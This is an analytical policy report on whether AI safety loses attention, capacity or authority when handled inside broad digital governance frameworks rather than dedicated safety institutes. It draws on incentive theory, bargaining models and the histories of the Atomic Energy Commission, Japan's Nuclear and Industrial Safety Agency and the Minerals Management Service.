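# AI Safety Inside Broader Digital Governance Frameworks

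## What is being compared, and how dilution can be measured

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems. Governments pursue it partly through dedicated institutions, especially AI safety institutes, which are state-backed technical bodies that test the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. They also pursue it through digital governance frameworks, which are agreements, forums and authorities that cover digital matters in general and include AI as one item among several. These broader frameworks came first and are still more common. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026) cites a count by the research group Global Partners Digital, which found more than 50 international AI governance initiatives by October 2023, most of them within existing forms of cooperation.

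Critics worry that AI safety is diluted or sidelined when it is handled within broader digital governance frameworks. Dilution means that safety stays on the agenda but loses attention, specificity, capacity or authority. Sidelining means that it drops off the agenda or moves to a body without influence on decisions. Checking either claim requires first settling what "safety" covers, and governments and researchers disagree about that.

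### Narrow and broad senses of AI safety

In the narrow sense, AI safety concerns severe misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control, where an AI system acts outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Nine heads of state and government and nine companies used this sense in November 2026 when they signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on cyber misuse, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, and loss of control.

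The broad sense of safety includes bias, privacy, harm to children, lost jobs and much else. Sengupta's own definition is broad, extending to harm to communities, democratic institutions and whole societies. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) describes a meeting in February 2026 at which many participants, particularly from the Global South, held that safety is primarily about harms already happening, such as discriminatory systems and misinformation. Some feared that a heavy emphasis on frontier risks would obscure those harms.

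Philosophers have defended the broad sense too. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They concede that AI safety researchers often behave as though only catastrophic risks from future systems count. But they argue that the broad concept would be the best one to have, because it lets people judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits, without drawing an arbitrary line between a biased model and a dangerous one.

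The case for the narrow sense rests on a division of labour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The 2025 edition had covered all four, but the team wanted to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high, and to complement broader assessments, including that of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

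The narrow sense is more useful for measuring dilution. Almost any text on AI policy would meet the broad one, so a ministry could replace its chapter on loss of control with one on jobs and show no dilution. However, a narrow count will sometimes record as dilution what a government regards as its most urgent safety work. The rest of this report therefore uses the narrow sense by default and notes where the broad sense would reverse the conclusion.

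That can happen even with a document that clearly takes safety seriously. The eight risk topics in the report by Bengio and colleagues fill 51 pages, according to its table of contents. All 51 pages are about safety in the broad sense, but only the 22 pages (43%) on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control are about safety in the narrow sense. Adding the pages on unreliable systems raises the narrow count to 27. If a digital ministry had published the same document, a critic using the narrow definition could have complained that less than half of it dealt with safety.

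A British decision in February 2025 divided people along the same line. The government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and wrote in the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The minister, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that the team's priorities had always been elsewhere and that his department handled such issues "in other places" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, saw the change as a loss. He told The Independent, for *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that it was unclear whether any plan remained to address those harms outside the institute. When a general digital body takes over frontier risks, it is equally worth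 asking whether the displaced topic has staff and funding elsewhere.

### Safety and security

The word "security" further complicates the comparison. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines a safe system as one that avoids causing unintended harm, and a secure system as one that withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and if noise garbles the message, the recipient's own computation will no longer match. The checksum is useless against a forger, who can change the message and compute a new one. Stopping a forger requires a code that depends on a secret key. Because accidents and attacks call for different tools, a body equipped to handle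 one may be poorly equipped to handle the other.

Governments do not keep to this usage. The "security" risks in the British press release are weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and in each case a person uses a working AI system to harm someone else. So "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attackers or protecting the public from people who use AI, and the two only partly overlap. Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so it is risky to read much into the English wording of translated texts.

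A change of label from safety to security is therefore weak evidence of dilution. Loss of control is the topic to watch. It can happen without anyone intending it, so it counts as safety under the distinction Lin and colleagues draw, and the British press release does not include it among its examples. But a press release is a poor guide to a work programme, and only the tests the institute runs can show whether the topic now gets less attention.

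### Four institutional designs

The separate safety institute is at one end of the range. The British one, founded in November 2023, was the first with public funding. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, groups it with the American and Japanese institutes. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of that study, all three are technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

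The next design is a safety unit inside a digital ministry. The closest large example is the European AI Office, part of the European Commission's digital department. CFG notes in *The AI Safety Institute Network* that the office has to balance safety against innovation and AI adoption. But it also enforces the EU's AI Act, which regulates advanced models among many other things.

Safety can also be one theme in a general forum. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, covers safety alongside subjects such as human rights and capacity-building (helping countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI).

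The last design is a clause in a trade agreement. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, limits governments' power to demand access to a program's source code, its human-readable instructions, as a condition of market access. Negotiators wrote the clause to protect trade secrets, but it can affect safety because an inspector may want to see that code.

These designs overlap. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which promotes AI as well as studying its risks. The press release of February 2025 also announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on public services and economic growth. The institute's position within the department would put it in the second group, but it is separate because its mandate is confined to risk.

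### Five tests

Whether safety has lost ground in any of these designs can be broken down into five tests.

- Attention is the share of an agenda, text or budget that goes to safety. The absolute amount belongs beside the share: a forum that moves from two safety sessions out of four to four out of twelve has cut the share from a half to a third and doubled the work.
- Specificity is the naming of hazards and of actions against them. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" names neither. A plan to screen commercial orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can turn a model's advice into a pathogen, names both.
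- Capacity covers staff, money and technical access, which means the chance to examine a model properly, preferably before its release.
- Authority is the power to compel. Does anyone have to hand over information, delay a release or pay a fine because this body decided so?
- Durability is survival of a change of government. Until such a change comes, the legal basis gives a hint, since a parliament's statute is usually harder to undo than a minister's decision.

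The Paris Declaration of 2026 scores differently on different measures. It scores high on attention, because nearly every commitment concerns safety or security, and fairly high on specificity. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training, and the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Some of the verbs are weaker, however. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk of safeguards being removed from openly released models, and the text sets no deadlines.

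The declaration has little capacity because it provides no staff or money and relies on existing networks of evaluators. On authority, it refers to standards that national authorities set or recognise, and it creates no penalty of its own. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. It is too soon after the signing to judge the declaration's durability.

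Adding the five results into one score would hide important differences. The European AI Office divides its attention more than the first safety institutes do, yet it has what *From Safety to Innovation*, in Tech Policy Press, quotes as a "much broader and stronger mandate". Which arrangement someone prefers will depend on whether they care more about focus or enforcement. Evidence of capacity and authority deserves more weight than evidence of attention and specificity, because a government needs a budget and a law to provide the first two and only a drafting committee to provide the others.

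A broad remit also doesn't have to produce vague text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers child safety and users' mental health along with cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and part of its secretariat came from Singapore's general digital regulator. Its priorities are still concrete, including, for instance, tests of what an openly released model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm. Because the paper is a research agenda with no authority, it counts against only one part of the dilution worry, the idea that safety must lose its specificity when it is covered alongside other harms.

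### The problem of comparison

Suppose that a country folds safety into its digital ministry and that safety then loses staff. The design may be to blame. To know, one would have to see the same country in the same years with a separate institute, and nobody can observe that. The usual substitute is another country or an earlier year, and between 2023 and 2026 too many things changed together for either to work well. Sengupta records most of the events up to February 2026:

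- November 2023: governments issue the Bletchley Declaration; the UK and the US announce safety institutes.
- May 2024: the Seoul summit adds innovation and inclusivity to safety and launches a network of institutes.
- September 2024: UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.
- January and February 2025: a new US administration revokes its predecessor's AI order; Paris hosts the AI Action Summit.
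- August 2025: the UN General Assembly sets up a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.
- December 2025: the network of institutes takes a name without the word "safety".
- February and July 2026: New Delhi hosts the AI Impact Summit; the Global Dialogue meets in Geneva.
- 9 November 2026: governments and companies sign the Paris Declaration.

The change of US administration in January 2025 disturbs the comparison most. The previous administration's order had directed NIST, the standards agency that houses the US institute, to write guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI. The new administration revoked that order, asked agencies to rescind what they had done under it and issued one aimed at American dominance in AI, as Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) recount in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*. Whatever happened to the US institute afterwards is better evidence of the effects of an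 election than of the merits of separate institutes. The UK, whose institute had the same design, also changed government, in July 2024, but under very different political conditions, and it kept its institute.

Commercial competition pushed every design in the same direction as American politics. Casper and colleagues put revenue growth from frontier models at over 400% in a year. Participants in the meeting that Tewari and Hickok describe complained that companies increasingly portray verification, which is routine in other safety-critical industries, as a barrier to innovation.

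Incidents, by contrast, increased attention to safety. Casper and colleagues report a steep rise in misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, and by November 2026 the signatories in Paris were discussing how to share information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents". A forum that met in late 2026 may therefore look stronger on safety than one that opened in 2025, even if their designs are identical.

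Countries' circumstances also influenced which designs they chose. The first institutes were set up in rich states that could hire technical staff. Tewari and Hickok note that some small island states are still building basic infrastructure and work through existing regional bodies. A direct comparison would therefore mostly measure differences in wealth between the two groups.

Comparing changes instead of levels removes some of this. If folding safety into a wider mandate does damage of its own, then the same shock should cost safety more in a folded body than in a dedicated one:

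effect of folding ≈ (change in the folded body) − (change in the dedicated body)

The subtraction is valid only if both bodies experienced the same shock and would otherwise have changed in parallel. An American election does not meet the first condition when one body is American and the other European. There are at most a few dozen bodies and only three years of records, so the formula is more useful for catching careless reasoning than for producing a numerical estimate.

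The designs also exist side by side, and people in one adjust to the others, which no statistical method can correct for. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report partly because a UN panel would cover the rest. A general forum may likewise spend less time on frontier risks because specialist institutes already study them. Its falling attention score would then reflect a division of labour. This would be dilution only if the specialists lacked the capacity to do the work, or if the people with authority ignored the specialists' findings.

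## Theoretical arguments for and against folding safety into wider mandates

Economists who study incentives inside organisations expect safety to suffer under wide mandates, because people with several jobs tend to favour the one with the most visible results. Bargaining theory suggests that wide mandates can help safety, because states that dislike a safety rule may accept it in exchange for something they want. Both arguments are sound given their assumptions, so the dispute is about which assumptions fit AI policy.

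### Why a shared mandate may starve safety

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard model of divided attention. A principal, such as an employer or a government, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee or a ministry, who splits effort between several tasks. The principal cannot see the effort, only results that depend partly on luck. In one of the paper's examples, critics warn that if teachers' pay depends on test scores, they will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which nobody can score.

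In a digital ministry, AI adoption is the task with a score. Officials can count the hospitals that use a new system or the firms that took a grant. Safety work succeeds when something does not happen, and it is hard to prove why it didn't. Call the effort on adoption t1 and the effort on safety t2, and let b1 and b2 be the rewards per unit of each. The agent then chooses t1 and t2 to maximise

b1·t1 + b2·t2 − C(t1 + t2)

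where C is the cost of effort to the agent. The important assumption is that cost depends only on total effort. Moving an hour from safety to adoption leaves the cost unchanged and changes the reward by b1 − b2. If b1 is larger by any amount, every hour that is free to move goes to adoption.

A government might reward adoption more even if it values the two tasks equally. A reward based on a noisy measure is partly a lottery, and a cautious agent wants compensation for the risk. For tasks that do not compete for time, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward as

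b = V / (1 + k·σ²)

where V is the value of one more unit of effort, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and k combines the agent's dislike of risk with how steeply the cost of effort rises. Suppose V is 3 for both tasks and k is 1. If the ministry measures adoption without error (σ² = 0) and safety with a variance of 2, then b1 = 3 and b2 = 1. A government that sets each reward separately, forgetting that the tasks compete for the same people, pays three times as much for adoption.

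Suppose the ministry's AI division has 20 staff. The law assigns 8 of them to adoption and 4 to safety, and the director assigns the other 8. Sending all 8 to adoption earns the director 24 points of credit, in the form of praise, promotion or next year's budget, compared with 16 for an even split and 8 for sending them all to safety. The director chooses adoption, which leaves safety with 4 of the 20 posts, when an even split would have given it 8. If the division then gains 8 more unassigned posts and the director sends those to adoption too, safety has 4 posts out of 28, and its share falls from 20% to 14% without anyone deciding to cut it.

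The all-or-nothing result is too sharp to take literally. The director would make the same choice with b2 at 2.9, but would switch all eight posts to safety at 3.1. If the first few safety specialists were especially productive, or if staff grew tired of doing only one kind of work, the director would divide the posts between safety and other work.

A more serious objection to the dilution argument is that adoption and safety work may help each other. A division that tests a model before hospitals buy it also learns about the model's hazards. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when effort on one task makes the other easier for the agent, there is more reason to reward the measurable task. The dilution argument therefore depends on adoption and safety competing for the same hours. That is more plausible for loss-of-control research, which has little to do with buying software, than for reliability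 testing.

One of the model's two main remedies is to stop rewarding the measurable task. Staff on a fixed wage still do some work, and since they gain nothing by favouring one task, they will follow instructions about how to divide their time. The paper proves that a fixed wage is best when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, even if staff do not mind risk. But few ministers who have promised growth from AI will agree to stop counting adoption.

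The other remedy is to separate the tasks. One agent gets the measurable work and strong rewards, and another gets the work that is hard to measure and weak rewards. A safety institute with six staff keeps all six on safety, however much credit adoption earns elsewhere. In the optimal arrangement, however, the second agent also has a lighter workload, so separation keeps safety staff focused on safety but does not guarantee that much safety work gets done. Somebody also has to decide how many posts the institute gets, and a finance ministry faces the original problem again when it compares results that can be counted with results that can't.

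The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fits their model, but all of it comes from private firms, not public bodies. Electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay.

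### Public agencies with several goals

In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applies the model to American federal agencies and predicts that an agency will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen without industry capture. It can happen even when officials share the legislature's aims, as long as legislators cannot be sure of this and so judge officials by results. Safety could therefore lose ground in a digital ministry even if its staff care about safety and nobody lobbies them.

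Public rewards are cruder than sales commissions. Congress can call agency heads to unpleasant hearings or change their budgets or jurisdiction, but all of this takes up legislators' time. Biber still thinks these rewards are strong enough to distort priorities. His main case is the US Forest Service, which a 1960 law told to manage forests for recreation, grazing, water and wildlife as well as timber. The service still strongly favored timber for years afterwards, in large part because it was slow to gather information about the other purposes. It changed markedly only in the later 1980s and 1990s, partly because it had hired people from other professions. An agency with several goals can therefore reform itself, but this can take decades, which may be too slow for AI policy.

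Biber takes seriously the objection that Congress simply wanted timber, since legislators kept requesting higher timber sales when they set the budget. He replies that the service's professional culture also played a part and that Congress has often tried to correct agencies that neglected a goal. The objection is at least as strong for AI. If a cabinet puts adoption first, its agencies will probably do the same under any design, and the cabinet can cut a separate institute as easily as a unit in a ministry.

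The most frequently cited solution is to split the agency, as Congress did with the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. But Biber thinks splitting has limited use. Separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land would need constant coordination, and a body created to coordinate them would have conflicting goals of its own.

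He describes two ways to leave the mixed agency intact and have another agency check it:

- In the "agency as lobbyist" model, the outside agency comments on decisions but cannot block them. A safety institute that advises a digital ministry before it buys or promotes a model would fit this description.
- In the "agency as regulator" model, the outside agency sets a minimum that the mixed agency must meet. American wildlife officials have this role under the Endangered Species Act, and citizens can sue to enforce it. The AI equivalent would be an institute whose failed test stops a deployment.

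The regulator model is more effective but more expensive. Biber cites the expansion of the Port of Oakland, where several permitting agencies, each with a single goal and a veto, had not settled whether to dredge after years of reviews and litigation. A safety body with a veto and no responsibility for AI's benefits could cause the same deadlock.

The formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) gives some support for keeping competing missions in one agency. Competing missions make an agency's priorities ambiguous, which hurts its performance. However, one agency can outperform two if the tasks need coordination, and coordination matters most where the ambiguity is most damaging. An agency's visible confusion about its goals is therefore not enough to show that splitting it would help.

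### Why a shared agenda may rescue safety

Agreements between states raise a different problem, because nobody can order the parties to do anything. Suppose three blocs must agree unanimously. Bloc A contains the states with frontier developers, while B and C contain states that mainly want computing power and training. The priorities that governments stated in the UN consultation are one check on how realistic this division is. The blocs are considering a safety measure, such as a duty to report serious AI incidents, and a capacity measure, such as a fund for computing power.

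| Proposal | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measure alone | +4 | −1 | −1 | B and C block it |
| Capacity measure alone | −1 | +3 | +3 | A blocks it |
| Both together | +3 | +2 | +2 | Passes |

Political scientists call this issue linkage. The safety measure fails in a forum confined to safety, even though its total value is positive (4 − 1 − 1 = 2), but it passes on a wider agenda. The bargain depends on A's veto over the capacity measure. Under majority voting, B and C could pass the capacity measure by themselves and drop the safety measure, which would leave each of them with 3 instead of 2.

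Negotiators can also weaken the safety measure instead of adopting or dropping it whole. Suppose they can set its strength s anywhere between 0 and 1, and its benefits and costs shrink in proportion. The package is then worth 4s − 1 to A and 3 − s each to B and C. A breaks even at s = 0.25 and accepts any strength from there up, assuming it signs when it breaks even. B and C accept any strength and prefer the lowest.

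If B and C control the drafting, A signs a safety measure at a quarter of its full strength. A diplomat can rightly say that linkage made the measure possible, since there would have been none without it, and a critic can rightly say that linkage weakened it, since the full-strength package would also have passed.

Even here, the parties could agree on stronger safety text. Raising s from 0.25 to 1 is worth 3 to A and costs B and C 0.75 each, so A could offer each of them another 1 in capacity funding and still gain 1. A's bargaining position also improves if it has an alternative. Suppose A could join a small safety club worth 2 to it, but would have to give up the club to sign the package. It would then reject any package with s below 0.75. The availability of a dedicated forum can thus strengthen the safety text in a general one, which is a reason not to treat the two designs purely as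 rivals.

Another fix is to make the benefits conditional. If the capacity measure shrinks along with the safety measure, the package is worth 3s to A and 2s to each of the others, and all three blocs prefer full strength. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement, in which an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have a mandate to share AI's benefits and monitor safeguards. Only states that complied with the safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips.

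This would be a broad mandate with a strong safety component, but it relies on a few firms controlling many steps in the chip supply chain, which gives their governments something scarce to withhold. Belfield concedes that the proposal would be much less compelling if progress no longer depended on vast computing power. The plan is also less generous than the fund in the example, since it threatens to take away chips that some states can already buy. A state that signs under that threat may comply only where inspectors can check.

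### One institution or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether AI governance belongs under one global institution or several. This question overlaps with that of wide mandates but differs from it, because a single global body could deal only with high-risk uses, such as autonomous weapons, while a dozen separate forums could each cover everything digital. They draw on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements, and much of that history is also relevant to mandates.

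Agreements with more members tend to have weaker commitments. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement wanted the United States to be able to join without a Senate vote, so they settled for national pledges with few legal obligations. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central AI body will probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation". Needing more states to sign therefore also weakens the safety text, however many other topics are on the agenda.

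Larger negotiations can also take longer. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, had a much wider agenda and took 125 parties 91 months to reach a 38% cut. Because the number of parties and topics both grew, the comparison cannot show which caused the delay. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow because a few states have far more at stake in the technology and companies know more about it than governments do.

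Forum shopping, in which governments choose the venue that suits them, can help or harm safety. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing states. Governments sometimes sideline an issue by moving it to a forum with little power, to placate voters. But campaigners against landmines left a stalled UN process and obtained a ban through a new treaty. Having many forums makes it easier both to sideline an issue and to get around a stalled process.

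The legitimacy argument for fewer, broader institutions is strongest where money is short. Participants must pay for delegates, travel and reports for each additional forum, so poorer states and civil society groups are the first to stay away. A specialist safety forum can end up writing rules for people who could not afford to attend. Defenders of fragmented governance reply that having many institutions allows experiments and reflects more diverse principles, although powerful states can more easily send delegates to all of them.

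Specialist bodies can also worsen other problems while solving their own. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to amend the protocol to cover them. By contrast, a powerful general regime with other priorities can weaken protections without ever discussing them. For example, the drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with WTO rules.

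Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse because states would be stuck with it. For now, they recommend watching whether separate bodies contradict each other, coordinate and fill gaps. They also warn that the real obstacle may be geopolitical, in which case reorganising institutions would only add complexity.

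Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, blames crowding for the lack of progress on international governance. It argues that experts or regional groups should first develop solutions for larger gatherings to adopt. The diagnosis is only partly convincing, because Chatham House also says that agreements have no chance without the US and China, and a smaller forum does not make those two governments any keener to agree. A better argument for small forums may be that they give the two countries' scientists a less political place to meet.

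### Splitting the AI summits into two tracks

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo written before the Paris summit of February 2025, recommends dividing the AI summits into two tracks to keep both focus and breadth. Track 1 would handle the governance of advanced AI, with a core group of states and the leading AI companies. Track 2 would bring in many more countries to discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The host would set the agenda for Track 2, but Track 1 members would set their own agenda, choose the hosts and steer the whole series.

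The first track is separate because no other forum concentrated on the most capable systems. The memo argues that a wider scope could entangle the summits in disputes like those over social media regulation, so it advises organisers to focus any political declaration on Track 1. Velasco and colleagues expect critics to say that a separate track creates artificial divisions within AI governance, but they think the unusual risks of advanced AI justify it.

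Legitimacy is the bigger difficulty. The memo lists 15 countries and the European Union as potential Track 1 members, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates but no country in Africa or Latin America. It calls for mechanisms to make the summits' results meet the needs of the Global South, but states outside the core group would have no vote on the rules for advanced AI.

This design is the recommended remedy in the multitask model, because success in the popular track can no longer draw attention away from safety. But it undoes the deal in the bargaining example. When the safety and capacity measures are in separate tracks, B and C have no reason to accept the safety measure, and A has no reason to accept the capacity measure.

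Whether a safety measure needs a wider mandate depends on who has to act on it. States that host developers can require tests before release on their own, and Belfield thinks governance of frontier AI can concentrate on five to ten companies. Track 1 is enough for such measures. But a worldwide system for reporting incidents or screening synthetic DNA orders has gaps wherever a state stays out. These measures need the wider bargain, so a two-track summit would have to link the tracks again to get them.

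### What each theory predicts

These arguments lead to different expectations about budgets, staffing and the wording of agreements.

| Theory | Expected record | Record that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask model | In a mixed body, unassigned posts and money go to countable work, and safety keeps only what a law or budget line reserves for it | Safety grows in step with adoption in a mixed body that reserves nothing for it |
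| Complementary tasks | Mixed bodies use the same tests and staff for adoption and safety, and a split leads to duplicated or contradictory work | Safety work improves after a split, and coordination does not suffer |
| Issue linkage | States without frontier developers accept safety duties mainly in texts that also offer them capacity-building | The same states accept equally strong duties with nothing in return |
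| Breadth against depth | Safety duties weaken as the number of signatories grows, even if the agenda stays the same | Large forums adopt rules as strict as those of small ones |
| Forum shopping | Governments move safety to a weaker venue when a stronger one approaches binding rules | Governments stay and accept the rules |
| Changed political priorities | Mixed and dedicated bodies under the same government lose safety staff together | Only the mixed bodies lose them |

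Giving safety a small share of the agenda is consistent with most of these theories, so counting agenda items will rarely help distinguish between them. Comparing successive drafts of an agreement is more informative. If the safety duties weaken from draft to draft while offers of capacity-building stay intact, bargaining is the more likely cause. If the duties were already weak in the first draft, before any other state had seen it, the cause is probably within the government or secretariat that wrote it.

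## What earlier safety regulators show about mixed mandates

Governments have often asked one body both to build up an industry and to keep it safe. Critics of these mixed mandates usually cite three cases, two American and one Japanese, in which a government later separated the two jobs. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a Harvard dissertation that became a book in 2017, compared 144 American agencies to test whether such cases are typical. Agencies with mixed mandates performed worse in his data, but their regulatory work scored no lower than their other work. At least one of the three separations also changed very little.

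### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. A 1954 law opened the way for commercial nuclear power, according to the *History* page of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses American reactors. From then on, the AEC had to both encourage the new industry and regulate it. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1997), an official history, describes the aim of regulating without restrictive rules that would slow the industry's growth. Safety can lose out even if no safety posts are cut, because the rules the staff enforce already reflect the concern for growth, an effect the multitask model does not capture.

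The AEC first tried to separate the two jobs internally. In 1961 it took the regulatory staff away from the general manager and gave them their own director, and in 1963 it moved them to a different site. But the same commissioners still ran both. Critics continued to say that the rules on reactor safety, plant location and environmental protection were inadequate, as EBSCO notes in its reference entry on the commission.

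In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked for a law separating its safety and promotional work. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that President Ford signed the law in October 1974 and that two new agencies opened the following January. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over promotion. Congress was responding to years of complaints rather than to a disaster inquiry.

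In March 1979, four years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the promotional philosophy of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. NRC (2014) credits the separation of regulation from promotion with making oversight of the industry credible, but the agency is not a neutral source on its own founding.

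### Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of Japan's economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which was independent of the bureaucracy and interviewed 1,167 people. The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reported that the commission also described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control.

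The inquiry found that NISA knew the plant needed structural reinforcement to meet new guidelines but left the work to TEPCO's discretion. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had done none of the required reinforcement on Units 1 to 3. The regulators and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but NISA made no rule about it.

The inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, attributed this partly to career incentives. He wrote that a Japanese bureaucrat's first duty is to defend his organisation's interests. NISA officials belonged to a ministry whose policy was to expand nuclear power. But Kurokawa also blamed habits of obedience and group loyalty across the country, and thought other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. If he was right, moving the inspectors to another ministry would solve only part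 of the problem.

Japan already had a second safety body outside the economy ministry, the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was an advisory body in the prime minister's Cabinet Office. The inquiry lists it among the organisations that failed to develop the most basic safety requirements. Its failure suggests that distance from the promoters is not enough, and fits Biber's view that outside agencies are less effective when they can only comment.

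In August 2011 the government announced that it would merge the two safety bodies and place the merged body under the environment ministry. The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened in September 2012. It applied stricter standards to existing reactors as well as new ones, and in November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant. Separation probably made that refusal easier. But the meltdowns also changed what the public would tolerate, so nobody can say how much of the new strictness comes from the regulator's design.

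### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was itself an attempt to fix a mixed mandate. Until 1982, the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, collected the royalties that companies owed for oil and gas from federal land. It did this so badly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. The Interior Department created MMS to collect the money properly, then also gave it the jobs of leasing the seabed to oil companies and regulating their rigs. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, given for a watchdog group, called royalties "a buried mission" at the Survey and complained that MMS had buried them again, along with inspections.

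In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started the largest oil spill in American history. By then, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) was collecting about $13 billion a year. The presidential commission on the spill concluded that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" and lacked the resources, expertise and rules to make drilling safe, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The commission also found that attempts to increase oversight had met regular and intense resistance (Grossman, 2011).

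Some inspectors were also too close to the industry. Staff in one Louisiana office accepted lunches, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from offshore operators. One employee told investigators that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

Carrigan doubts that the desire for revenue corrupted safety regulation. The revenue division was based in Colorado and the offshore division mainly on the Gulf coast. They employed people from different professions and used separate computer systems, and the offshore division did not even pass on all the production data that the revenue auditors needed. Rig inspectors therefore had little reason to think about royalties.

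But Carrigan's own budget figures suggest that revenue collection hurt safety in a different way. From 1983 to 1997, the offshore division's budget fell by 38% after inflation, and its regulatory programme's by 24%. The division's staff shrank from almost 1,100 to 853, while the revenue division grew from 466 people to 691. Congress kept finding mistakes in revenue collection, especially in payments owed to Native Americans, and sent more money to fix them. In the six years when a House oversight committee questioned MMS about revenue, counting the following year as well, the revenue division's budget grew by about $9.3 million a year more than the offshore division's.

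This resembles the multitask problem, except that the people who favoured the measurable task were in Congress. Auditors can find missing royalties at any time, but weak regulation may go unnoticed until there is an accident. Splitting MMS earlier might not have protected the regulators' budget, though, because separate agencies in the same department would also have competed for money.

A change in funding helped more. Congress had let MMS keep some of the rent from leases that were not yet producing oil, and in 1997 it allowed the agency to spend this money on core offshore work, including regulation. Over the next 12 years, the regulatory programme's budget grew by 28%, although other causes, such as growing interest in deep-water drilling, may have contributed. Critics thought the change gave MMS another reason to please the industry. Carrigan replies that Congress fixed the amount in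 advance, and that an agency trying to protect its rental income would have delayed drilling, since rent stopped once a lease began producing.

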